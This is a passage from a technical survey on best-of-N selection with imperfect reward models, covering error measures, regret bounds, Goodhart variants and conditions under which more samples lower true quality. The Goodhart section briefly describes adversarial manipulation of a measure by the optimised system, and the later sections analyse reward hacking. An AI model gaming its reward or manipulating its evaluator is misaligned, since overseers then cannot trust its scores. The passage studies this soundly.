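The bounds also describe the worst case over all error patterns with the same average, and many patterns do much less harm. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the average error of the selected output is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln N}$, regardless of how the errors relate to the true reward. For $N = 1000$, that is $3.7\,\varepsilon$, compared with the general limit of $32\,\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues note that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their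 bounds may be conservative.

Sriraman and Block object more strongly to the measure, because rescaling the scores changes $\varepsilon^2$ but not what best-of-N returns. In the four-output example, the formula $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$ gives a best $N$ of 16, which is close to the true value of 17 only by luck. If the misjudged outputs scored 3 instead of 1.5, best-of-N would behave the same, but $\varepsilon$ would double and the formula would give 10. Sriraman and Block conclude that the gap between best-of-N and the floor is an artifact of the assumptions, and prove that a well-tuned $N$ is optimal when one measures both errors and successes by pairwise comparisons. The two results are compatible because, as Block points out in the 2026 talk *When Best-of-N is Worse*, whether best-of-N is optimal depends on the coverage, the quality of the reward model, and how one measures success.

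## Does the answer change if error or quality is measured differently?

Sriraman and Block (COLT 2026) use an error measure that depends only on the order of the scores, because rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N chooses. They make this argument for every selection rule, but tilting with a fixed $\beta$ does respond to the scale. They also measure quality by win rate instead of average true reward. Together, the two changes lead to a more favorable verdict on best-of-N than Huang and colleagues reached.

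### Pairwise error and win rate

For any reward $r$, let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if $y$ has the higher reward, 0 if $y'$ does, and ½ if they tie. The *pairwise error* compares the verdicts of the estimated and true rewards on two independent draws from the base model:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y') - \phi_{r^*}(y,y')\big|.$$

A reversed verdict counts 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts ½. In the four-output example, the verdicts differ only when exactly one of the two outputs is misjudged:

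| Misjudged output paired with | Probability | True verdict | Estimated verdict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.0020 | loses | wins | 0.0020 |
| Mediocre | 0.0120 | loses | wins | 0.0120 |
| Poor | 0.0058 | ties | wins | 0.0029 |

The pairwise error is the sum of the contributions, 0.0169, whatever score above 1 the misjudged outputs get.

The *win rate* of a sampler is the probability that its output beats a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting half. Write $u^*(y)$ for the probability that the particular output $y$ wins such a comparison under the true reward. The win rate of an output distribution $p$ is then

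$$W(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[u^*(y)].$$

So the win rate is itself an average reward, with each output's true reward replaced by its rank among the base model's outputs. In the example, $u^*$ is 0.95 for good outputs, 0.60 for mediocre ones and 0.15 for poor and misjudged ones. Substituting the probabilities for best-of-N gives

$$W(N) = 0.15 + 0.80\cdot 0.99^N - 0.35\cdot 0.89^N - 0.45\cdot 0.29^N.$$

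The win rate starts at 50%, peaks at 77.7% for $N = 15$, and is below 50% from $N = 83$ onwards. The average true reward peaks at $N = 17$ and falls below the base model's at $N = 92$, so in this example over-optimisation begins slightly earlier when quality is measured by win rate.

For right-or-wrong outputs, win rate and accuracy rank all samplers identically, because the win rate is $(1-\pi)/2$ plus half the sampler's accuracy, where $\pi$ is the base accuracy.

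### The bound for best-of-N

Sriraman and Block bound the regret in win rate, $W(q) - W(p_N)$, against any comparison policy $q$. They describe coverage with the *excess mass*

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - M\right)_{\!+}\right],$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. This is the share of $q$'s probability that one would have to move elsewhere so that no output is more than $M$ times as probable as under the base model. A policy that returns only the good outputs in the example makes them ten times as probable, so its excess mass is 0.5 at $M = 5$ and zero from $M = 10$ onwards.

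The proof introduces a capped policy $q_M$, the closest policy to $q$ that respects this limit. Let $\hat W$ be the win rate with the verifier as judge. The regret then splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{W(q) - \hat W(q_M)}_{\text{cap } q \text{ and change the judge}} + \underbrace{\hat W(q_M) - \hat W(p_N)}_{\text{search with } N \text{ candidates}} + \underbrace{\hat W(p_N) - W(p_N)}_{\text{change the judge back}}.$$

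Capping moves a share $\mathcal{E}_M$ of the probability, which lowers the win rate by at most $\mathcal{E}_M$ because a win rate lies between 0 and 1. Changing the judge lowers it by at most $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, because the capped policy raises the probability of any output, and therefore of any disagreement between the judges, by at most a factor of $M$.

The search part uses an imitator, as in the squared-error proof, but this one imitates $q_M$. It rejects all $N$ candidates with probability at most $e^{-N/M}$. If it rejects them all, it returns one of them anyway, which lowers its win rate by at most ½ on average. As before, best-of-N has an estimated win rate at least as high as the imitator's.

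In the last part, best-of-N makes no output more than $N$ times as probable, so changing the judge back costs at most $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. Together,

$$W(q) - W(p_N) \le \mathcal{E}_M + (M+N)\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \tfrac12 e^{-N/M}.$$

Choosing $M = N/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$ makes the last term negligible. Up to a logarithm, the regret is then of order $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ plus the excess mass at that $M$. If we know only the coverage coefficient $C$, we can bound the excess mass by $C/(4M)$. The best $N$ is then of order $\sqrt{C/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$ and the regret is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$, both up to logarithms.

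In the example, if $q$ is the policy that returns only good outputs, the explicit bound has a minimum of 0.52, at $M = 10$ and $N = 11$. The actual regret there is 0.18. The base model's regret is 0.45, which is already below the bound, so the bound doesn't guarantee that best-of-N improves on a single draw.

The pairwise bound is much tighter when the misjudged outputs are a hundred times rarer. The pairwise error falls to 0.00017, and the bound at $N = 57$ is 0.013, compared with an actual regret of 0.005. The cube-root formula for squared error gave 0.131 for the same defect, even with its constants left out. The squared-error bound is looser because rare, large errors raise it more. If a share $d$ of outputs is overrated by a full point, those outputs contribute $\sqrt{Nd}$ to the squared-error bound but at most $2Nd$ to the pairwise bound, and $2Nd$ is far smaller than $\sqrt{Nd}$ when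 $Nd$ is small.

This advantage disappears for verifiers that often misrank pairs. A verifier that misranks 20% of pairs has $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = 0.2$, so with five candidates the term $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ already equals 1, the largest possible win rate.

Many evaluations compare a system with a different model, such as GPT-4, rather than with its own base model. Sriraman and Block extend the bound to this case by multiplying the error term by $L$, the largest factor by which the other model makes any output more probable than the base model does. $L$ may be very large if the other model is much stronger.

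### Why no algorithm does much better

The matching lower bound applies to every algorithm that draws outputs from the base model and receives their scores. For each such algorithm, Sriraman and Block construct a problem on which it performs badly, assuming that no single output has positive probability.

Suppose the verifier gives every output the same score. The algorithm's weights $w = p/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ average 1, so at least half of the base model's outputs have a weight of 2 or less. Suppose also that a share $\varepsilon$ of all outputs, taken from this half, has a true reward of 1 and all others have a true reward of 0. The pairwise error is then at most $\varepsilon$, and the algorithm returns an output with reward 1 with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this probability is at most 2%, while a comparison policy that makes these outputs 25 times as probable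 returns one 25% of the time. The algorithm's regret in win rate is therefore at least $(0.25-0.02)/2 = 0.115$.

In general, the construction forces a regret of at least a constant times the smallest value of $M\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_M$ over all $M$. Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ matches this lower bound up to a logarithm, so it is nearly optimal in the worst case.

The number of draws is also close to the minimum. Suppose the score is perfect and only one output in 100 is valuable. With probability $0.99^N$, none of the $N$ candidates is valuable, and the regret is ½ under any selection rule. Keeping the average regret below 0.05 therefore takes at least 230 draws.

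### Why best-of-N can be both optimal and suboptimal

Sriraman and Block explain the difference from the earlier result by rare outputs with very high rewards, which can dominate an average reward but hardly affect a win rate. A small example makes the point. Let 99.9% of outputs have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, and let the verifier score them exactly. The remaining 0.1% are brilliant, with a true reward of 1, but the verifier ranks them below everything else. The pairwise error is only 0.002. With 100 candidates:

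| Verifier | Win rate | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.0% | 0.104 |
| Ranks brilliant outputs last | 98.9% | 0.010 |

The flawed verifier lowers the win rate by 0.1 percentage points but the average true reward by 90%, so a low pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high expected reward. Whether this matters depends on the use. Someone searching for one drug candidate that works would care about the brilliant outputs, while someone choosing polite replies might reasonably prefer the win rate.

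Sriraman and Block prove more generally that with unbounded rewards, the loss of expected reward can be arbitrarily large even as the pairwise error and the excess mass approach zero. Their proof multiplies the true rewards by a huge constant, which leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. The loss it guarantees is only a small fraction of the comparison policy's expected reward, so the example above is more worrying.

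Conversely, a tiny squared error does not guarantee a low pairwise error. Suppose 90% of outputs have true rewards within 0.0005 of one another, the other 10% are much better, and the verifier adds or subtracts 0.001 at random. The mean squared error is only one millionth, but the pairwise error is above 0.2 because the noise often reverses the order of nearly equal outputs. These reversals barely reduce the average reward.

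The rare-output explanation is incomplete, because the change in the error measure also matters. If expected reward remains the goal, with rewards between 0 and 1, but we measure the verifier by its mean *absolute* error, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\delta|$, the three-part proof still works, apart from the factor of ½ in the search term. The lower-bound construction also still works, since a verifier that scores everything 0 and misses a share $\varepsilon$ of outputs worth 1 has a mean absolute error of $\varepsilon$. Best-of-N is therefore nearly optimal for expected reward too, if we know only the verifier's mean absolute error.

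A bound on the squared error is more informative than one on the mean absolute error, because it also limits how often large errors occur. For $C = 16$ and a mean absolute error of 0.01, there are problems on which every sampler loses about 0.4. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the cautious sampler of Huang and colleagues can reach a loss of order 0.04, while the corresponding figure for best-of-N is 0.117. Best-of-N performs no worse here than under the weaker assumption, but it looks suboptimal because it cannot make full use of the extra information.

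### Calibrated scores and the tilted error

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* keeps a form of squared error, but one that doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. An earlier version, from July 2025, used raw rewards. The final version, published at ICLR 2026, first *calibrates* them by replacing each response's reward with the probability that the response beats a draw from the base model. The calibrated true reward is the $u^*(y)$ defined above, and the calibrated score $\hat u(y)$ is the same probability computed from the verifier's scores. Regret in calibrated reward is therefore regret in win rate.

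The *tilted error* is

$$\varepsilon_\beta^2 = \beta\,\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{(\hat u(y)-u^*(y))^2}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where a smaller $\beta$ again means stronger selection. In the four-output example, the calibrated score overrates misjudged outputs by 0.845 and is within 0.01 for all others. The tilted error rises from 0.007 for very large $\beta$, where it is the mean squared error of the calibrated scores, to 0.038 at $\beta = 0.25$ and 0.714 in the limit of strong selection, where it is the largest squared error.

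Let $C^*$ be one divided by the base model's probability of producing an output with the highest true reward, and $\hat C$ the same for the highest estimated reward. For soft best-of-N with weights $\exp(\hat u/\beta)$, the regret against always returning a truly best output is at most

$$\varepsilon_\beta\big(\sqrt{\hat C} + \sqrt{C^*}\big) + \sqrt{2\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{\hat C - 1}{N}\Big)} + \beta\log C^*.$$

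The first term accounts for the verifier's errors, the second for the limited number of candidates, and the third for the reward lost by selecting softly instead of always taking the top-scoring candidate. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the third term vanishes and $\varepsilon_\beta$ becomes the largest absolute error, which gives the bound for ordinary best-of-N.

As $N$ grows, the second term also goes to zero, so the bound stays finite, whereas Huang and colleagues' $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ keeps growing. This requires $\hat C$ and $C^*$ to be finite, meaning that the base model has a positive probability of producing a top-scoring output and a truly best one. The guarantee is weak for long texts, because the highest-scoring text may be a single string that the base model almost never produces, which would make $\hat C$ extremely large. The finiteness assumption also conflicts with another assumption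 in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, that calibrated rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, because under an exactly uniform distribution the probability of reaching the maximum is zero.

Win-rate regret cannot exceed 1, so a finite bound above 1 is useless. In the four-output example, where $C^* = 10$ and $\hat C = 100$, the bound approaches $0.845 \times (10 + 3.16) = 11.1$, while the actual regret approaches 0.80. In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, with both constants equal to 20, a largest error of 1 and 256 candidates, the bound is 9.3.

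The bound is looser than it needs to be because its proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the mean squared error of the calibrated scores, then replaces that error with the larger tilted error. Without the replacement, the limit in the four-output example falls from 11.1 to 1.12. The bound stays finite because best-of-N can make an output at most $\hat C$ times as probable, however many candidates it draws, and not because of the largest error.

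*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also gives a lower bound on the regret, but this bound subtracts up to $N$ times the largest error from a term that is at most 1. The bound is negative unless the verifier is almost perfect, so it doesn't show how tight the upper bound is.

### Which errors can be measured?

| Measure | Affected by rescaling the score? | Bound for best-of-N, without constants and logarithms | Main assumptions |
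|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Yes | Expected reward: $C/N + \varepsilon\sqrt N$ | Bounded numerical rewards |
| Pairwise error | No | Win rate: $\mathcal{E}_N + N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ | A consistent true ranking |
| Tilted error of calibrated scores | No | Win rate: $\varepsilon_0(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}) + \sqrt{\hat C/N}$ | A true ranking, and top outputs that the base model can produce with positive probability |

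Estimating the mean squared error requires numerical true rewards on the same scale as the score, and these rarely exist for stories or conversations. Estimating the pairwise error requires only comparisons between two of the base model's outputs for the same prompt, as in the data used to train reward models. The bound is also linear in $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, so for fixed $N$ and $M$ it applies directly to averages over prompts.

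Noisy labels make small pairwise errors hard to measure. If people pick the worse output in a quarter of comparisons, independently of the verifier's mistakes, a perfect verifier disagrees with 25% of the labels, and one that misranks 1.7% of pairs disagrees with about 26%. With 1000 comparisons, the noise-corrected estimate of the verifier's error has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.7% being measured. At $N = 64$, the pairwise error must be even smaller, below 0.0016 (0.16%), to keep the term $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ under 0.1.

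Even with perfect labels, a random sample can easily miss rare defects, as it can when estimating the squared error.

The tilted error is the hardest of the three to estimate under strong selection, because it then depends on the single worst output. In its experiments, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* calibrated each reward model with 256 responses per prompt. A sample of that size is large enough to rank ordinary outputs reasonably well, but it is too small to estimate the largest error among outputs that appear once in 10,000 draws, or the value of $\hat C$ if the sample contains no top-scoring output.

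*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (November 2026) tests how well such statistics predict the regret of best-of-32, using Preference Proxy Evaluations, a public dataset with correctness labels and reward-model scores for 32 answers to each question. It covers 14 scorers, including one that only measures length, on five benchmarks. Ranking the scorers by pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by actual regret. The median rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) across benchmarks was 0.86, compared with 0.64 when the scorers were ranked by the ordinary correlation between scores and correctness.

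The statistics guaranteed almost nothing about regret. All but one were compatible with a regret of 1, the largest possible, and the exception lowered the limit only to 0.992. The scorers often performed poorly in practice too. In 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and benchmark, the scorer did worse than always returning the answer in the same position, with the position chosen in hindsight.

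## When does drawing more samples make the result worse?

As $N$ grows, one verifier may keep improving the output while another with the same average error makes it worse with almost every extra candidate. The outcome depends on how true reward and error combine to produce the highest scores.

### Disappointment without harm

Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the verifier adds an independent normal error with the same mean and variance. The estimated reward then has variance 2. The largest of 100 standard normal numbers averages 2.51, so the highest estimated reward among 100 outputs averages $2.51\sqrt2 = 3.55$. True reward and error contribute equally to the variance of the estimate, so an output with estimated reward $s$ has an average true reward of $s/2$. The selected output therefore has an average true reward of 1.77, and the other 1.77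 is error.

| $N$ | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

More candidates always help, but as their number grows, the highest score overstates the chosen candidate's quality by a larger amount. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. The highest of many estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

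Halving every score removes the disappointment but doesn't change which output wins. The correction affects selection only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose output A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and output B scores 4 with an error variance of 4. The best forecasts of their true rewards are $3/2 = 1.5$ and $4/5 = 0.8$, so best-of-N returns B even though A has the higher expected reward. Most of the serious failures in this section come from unequal noise like this or from errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

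### Variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such breakdowns.

- *Regressional*: the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as in the normal example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone, and rates it the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction.
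- *Extremal*: selection reaches outputs so unusual that the correlation seen among ordinary ones no longer holds. The change can be abrupt, which makes it harder to anticipate.
- *Causal*: the measure rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.
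- *Adversarial*: the system under optimisation manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak for this and warned that its curves might not hold for stronger ones.

These mechanisms alone don't determine how bad the result will be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs. Neither form occurs in the normal example, because more selection keeps helping.

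### Four shapes of error, four limits

For best-of-N with bounded true rewards, Gui and colleagues (October 2026) work out which errors lead to which result. They start with an error that is independent of the true reward. Take right-or-wrong outputs with base accuracy $\pi$. A correct output that scores $s$ must have an error of $s - 1$, and an incorrect one an error of $s$. If $p_\delta$ is the probability density of the error, Bayes' rule gives

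$$\text{odds that an output with score } s \text{ is correct} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_\delta(s-1)}{p_\delta(s)}.$$

An extreme score always involves a large error. The chance that an output with score $s$ is correct depends on how much less likely an error of $s$ is than an error of $s - 1$. The table gives this chance for a base accuracy of 50%. The error depends on quality only in the last row.

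| Error | $s = 2$ | $s = 5$ | $s = 20$ | Best-of-N accuracy as $N$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | almost 100% | keeps rising towards 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | rises to a plateau at 73% |
| Student's $t$, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% | peaks, then returns to 50% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for correct and 1.5 for incorrect outputs | 69% | 12% | almost 0% | peaks, then falls to 0% |

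With normal errors, the logarithm of the density falls like $-t^2/2$, so each additional unit of error reduces the density by a larger factor. At $s = 5$ the smaller error is 90 times as likely as the larger one, and at $s = 20$ the factor is in the hundreds of millions. A higher score therefore makes it more likely that the output is correct.

The Laplace distribution has density proportional to $e^{-|t|/b}$, where $b$ is its scale. Each additional unit of error divides the density by $e^{1/b}$, however large the error already is. A score of 20 is therefore no better evidence of correctness than a score of 2, and the odds stay at 2.7 to 1.

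Student's $t$ distribution has much heavier tails than a normal distribution, falling off like a power of $t$. Errors of 19 and 20 are almost equally likely, so a score of 20 gives hardly any information about whether the output is correct. As the score increases, the probability that the output is correct returns towards its value before scoring.

Gui and colleagues' general result covers all independent errors whose log-density has a limiting slope. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which $\log p_\delta(t)$ falls when $t$ is very large. As $N$ grows, the average true reward of best-of-N approaches

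$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^* e^{\lambda r^*}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\lambda r^*}]}.$$

For normal errors, $\lambda$ is infinite and the limit is the highest possible true reward. For errors with heavier tails than Laplace, such as Student's $t$, Pareto or log-normal, $\lambda$ is zero and the limit is the base model's average true reward. For Laplace errors, $\lambda = 1/b$ and the limit is the true reward that exponential tilting with a perfect verifier would achieve at $\beta = b$.

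There is also an exact condition for safety. If the logarithm of the error density is concave, so that an extra unit of error never becomes cheaper as errors grow, then more candidates never lower the average true reward, whatever the base model. For any other error density, some right-or-wrong problem exists in which quality falls with the score somewhere in the ranking. (By the quantile identity, this is necessary for best-of-N to get worse, but not always sufficient.)

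#### How soon the limits matter

When the reward model's errors are normally distributed, accuracy keeps improving as candidates are added, but slowly. Raising the top score by one unit takes roughly $e^{s/\sigma^2}$ times as many candidates, where $s$ is the current top score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. At $s = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$, that is about 150 times as many. When the errors have exponential tails, as in a Laplace distribution, accuracy approaches the plateau quickly, and candidates beyond that point are wasted.

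With the $t$ errors in the table, accuracy peaks at about 73% with 11 candidates, then falls to about 66% at $N = 100$ and 54% at $N = 10{,}000$. For right-or-wrong outputs with 50% base accuracy, Gui and colleagues find that the best $N$ is 5, 11 and 22 to 24 for one, three and five degrees of freedom, respectively. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes these optima but lowers the maximum accuracy.

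To test the classification, Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of reward distribution, error type and correlation between score and true reward, with up to 512 candidates. For bounded, uniformly distributed rewards:

- Normal errors never produced a decline, and neither did Laplace errors.
- Student's $t$ errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced one at all six correlations, from 0.5 to 0.95.
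- With 30 degrees of freedom, accuracy was still rising at $N = 512$. The theory predicts an eventual decline here too, but at a rate proportional to $N^{-1/30}$, which is far too slow to show up in 512 draws.

A better verifier delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the loss after the peak from 0.50 to 0.30. Rewards ranged from $-1.73$ to $1.73$.

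Even if only a small fraction of the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, best-of-N returns to the base average as $N$ grows. If one error in 10,000 comes from a $t$ distribution and the rest are normal, nearly all of the most extreme scores come from the $t$ distribution. But by the invisible-tail lemma, these errors hardly matter until $N$ approaches 10,000. The limiting behavior is therefore less informative about a system that draws 16 candidates than it may seem.

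### When bad outputs get noisier scores

The independence assumption is strong. For right-or-wrong outputs, it requires the score distributions of correct and incorrect outputs to be identical except for a shift. The last row of the table drops this requirement, and the result becomes worse than the base model's even though all errors are normally distributed.

If errors at true reward $r$ are normal with standard deviation $\sigma(r)$, the log-density of a score $s$ is

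$$-\frac{(s-r)^2}{2\sigma(r)^2} - \log\sigma(r) + \text{constant} = -\frac{s^2}{2\sigma(r)^2} + \frac{s\,r}{\sigma(r)^2} + \dots$$

For very large $s$, the $s^2$ term, which depends on the true reward $r$ only through the spread, dominates the $s\,r$ term. An extreme score therefore most likely belongs to whichever kind of output has the noisiest scores. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N converges to the reward level with the largest spread, provided that there is only one such level. Selection therefore ends up with the best outputs if their scores are the noisiest, and with the worst if theirs are.

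In 12 further simulations, quality never declined within 512 draws when the verifier's scores were noisier for better outputs. When the scores were noisier for worse outputs, quality declined at four of the six correlations, and after the largest decline best-of-N did worse than random selection. In one of these four cases, the verifier still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. The toy safety filter in an earlier section failed in the same way, because the unsafe outputs had noisier scores.

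### A race between two maxima

Yano and colleagues turn this mechanism into a formula for when the decline sets in. Best-of-N returns a correct output if the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Let the scores of correct outputs be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect outputs normal with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest of many normal scores is roughly the mean plus $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations, so the two maxima are level when

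$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln N} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

Solving for $N$ gives the logarithm of the turnover $N^\star$:

$$\ln N^\star = \frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

In the table, correct outputs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The turnover is then at $e^2 \approx 7.4$ candidates. With fewer candidates, the higher mean of the correct outputs matters more than the wider spread of the incorrect ones, and with more candidates the reverse is true.

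The formula gives only the scale of the optimum, because it leaves out the base accuracy and overstates the maximum of a small sample. For seven draws, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is 2.0, while the true average maximum is 1.35. For a base accuracy of 50%, direct calculation shows that accuracy peaks at about 65% with five candidates. It falls back to the base level at about 60 candidates and to 21% at $N = 1000$.

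The turnover point $N^\star$ is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. It rises to about 3000 if the incorrect outputs have a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5. At 1.1 it is $5\times10^{21}$, so nobody would ever see a decline. A developer would need precise estimates of both spreads to tell these cases apart.

Yano and colleagues add that an imperfect verifier slows improvement. The chance of returning a wrong answer falls exponentially with $N$ under a perfect verifier, but no faster than roughly a power of $N$ under an imperfect one with normally distributed scores, even if that chance eventually approaches zero.

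### Which way the curve bends

The direction of the curve at the start and its direction at the end depend on different things. Going from one candidate to two helps if a random correct output outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time, which for normal scores means $\mu_c > \mu_w$. The limit for large $N$ depends on the tails. For normal scores the two conditions combine into the four regimes that Khalaf and colleagues name:

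| | Correct outputs have the wider spread | Incorrect outputs have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct outputs have the higher mean** | Monotonic improvement | Reward hacking: a rise, then a fall |
| **Incorrect outputs have the higher mean** | Reward grokking: a fall, then a rise | Immediate decline |

If correct and incorrect outputs have equally spread scores, the result can only improve steadily or decline steadily as N grows, depending on which group has the higher mean. With normal scores, the logarithm of the density ratio between correct and incorrect outputs is a quadratic function of the score. Quality therefore changes direction at most once along the ranking, and so does the best-of-N curve, which rules out any shape beyond the four regimes. Yano and colleagues reproduced all four in simulations with base accuracies between 5% and 50%.

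In the reward hacking regime, Khalaf and colleagues call the selection strength at which over-optimisation begins the *hacking threshold*. The title of their main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is stronger than the result, because the theorem allows for steady improvement. The normal example at the start of this section has no threshold.

### Unlimited rewards and KL penalties

No result for bounded rewards covers cases where some outputs are enormously better than others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies such cases for two kinds of optimisation, including rejection sampling with an ever higher threshold $\tau$.

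Two theorems cover independent errors. If the error is heavy-tailed, and the tail of the true reward is lighter by more than a factor of $t$, then the average true reward of the accepted outputs returns to the base average as $\tau$ grows. If the error tail is so light that the share of errors above $t$ that also exceed $t + 1$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit. Neither theorem covers Laplace errors, because that share stays at $e^{-1/b}$ however large $t$ is.

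The condition on the true reward's tail is essential. If true reward and error are independent and follow the same distribution with a finite mean, then by symmetry each accounts for half of any score on average, as in the normal example. Drawing more candidates then keeps helping, however heavy the tail. A heavy-tailed error does harm only if its tail is heavier than the true reward's. The same errors may therefore be tolerable in a search where a few candidates are worth a thousand times the average.

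Dependence can spoil the good outcome. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal, and the verifier adds normal noise with variance 4 to outputs with true rewards between $-1$ and 1 but scores all others exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Very high scores nevertheless come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so the true reward of the accepted outputs stays finite. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because within the noisy group, normal errors still favor the best outputs.)

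#### Small divergence, huge score

The other kind of optimisation is training with a KL penalty, which is supposed to keep the model where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

Suppose that scores exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$. A policy returns an output scoring above 1000 one time in a hundred and otherwise samples from the base model. Its average score is about 15 points higher than the base model's, at a divergence of only 0.15. With scores above 100,000 one time in 10,000, the gain is the same and the divergence drops to 0.0024. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average true reward can hardly have changed, because 99.99% of the outputs are sampled as before. Kwa and colleagues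 call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. Their proof does not require the reward model's error to be independent of the true reward, but it shows only that such policies exist. Whether training produces one depends on the training method, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence both grow.

They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true rewards, and true rewards are unbounded, the best policy's expected true reward grows without limit as the penalty $\beta$ shrinks. The best policy is the exponential tilt, which reweights outputs by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, and independent errors cancel out of its expected true reward. But the tilt exists only if the average of $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ is finite, so the result needs tails lighter than Laplace's. With Laplace errors of scale $b$ and bounded true rewards, the tilt no longer exists once $\beta$ falls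 to $b$. As $\beta$ approaches $b$ from above, the tilt's expected true reward approaches the value at which best-of-N plateaus.

#### Does best-of-N escape?

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. The result assumes that scores are *sub-Weibull*, meaning that the probability of a score beyond $t$ is at most $2\exp(-(t/K)^\theta)$ for some constants $K$ and $\theta$, where a smaller $\theta$ allows heavier tails. It also assumes that the output distribution of best-of-N can be recovered from its score distribution. Under these assumptions, the average score exceeds the base model's by at most a constant times $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$.

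The result is compatible with the pessimistic ones, because it concerns a different quantity:

| Result | Selection | Assumptions | Conclusion for heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues | Best-of-N | Bounded true reward, independent error | True reward returns to the base average |
| Kwa and colleagues, thresholds | Ever higher threshold | True reward with a much lighter tail than the error, independent error | True reward returns to the base average |
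| Kwa and colleagues, KL penalty | Any policy close to the base model | Heavy-tailed score, light-tailed true reward | Unlimited score, true reward no better than the base model's |
| Zhang and colleagues | Best-of-N | Sub-Weibull score | Score grows slowly; no conclusion about true reward |

Sub-Weibull scores with $\theta$ below 1 can be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense, but they cannot have power-law tails such as $x^{-3}$. If independent errors have a tail like $\exp(-\sqrt t)$ and true rewards are bounded, the score of best-of-N grows no faster than $(\log N)^2$, while its true reward falls back to the base average as $N$ increases.

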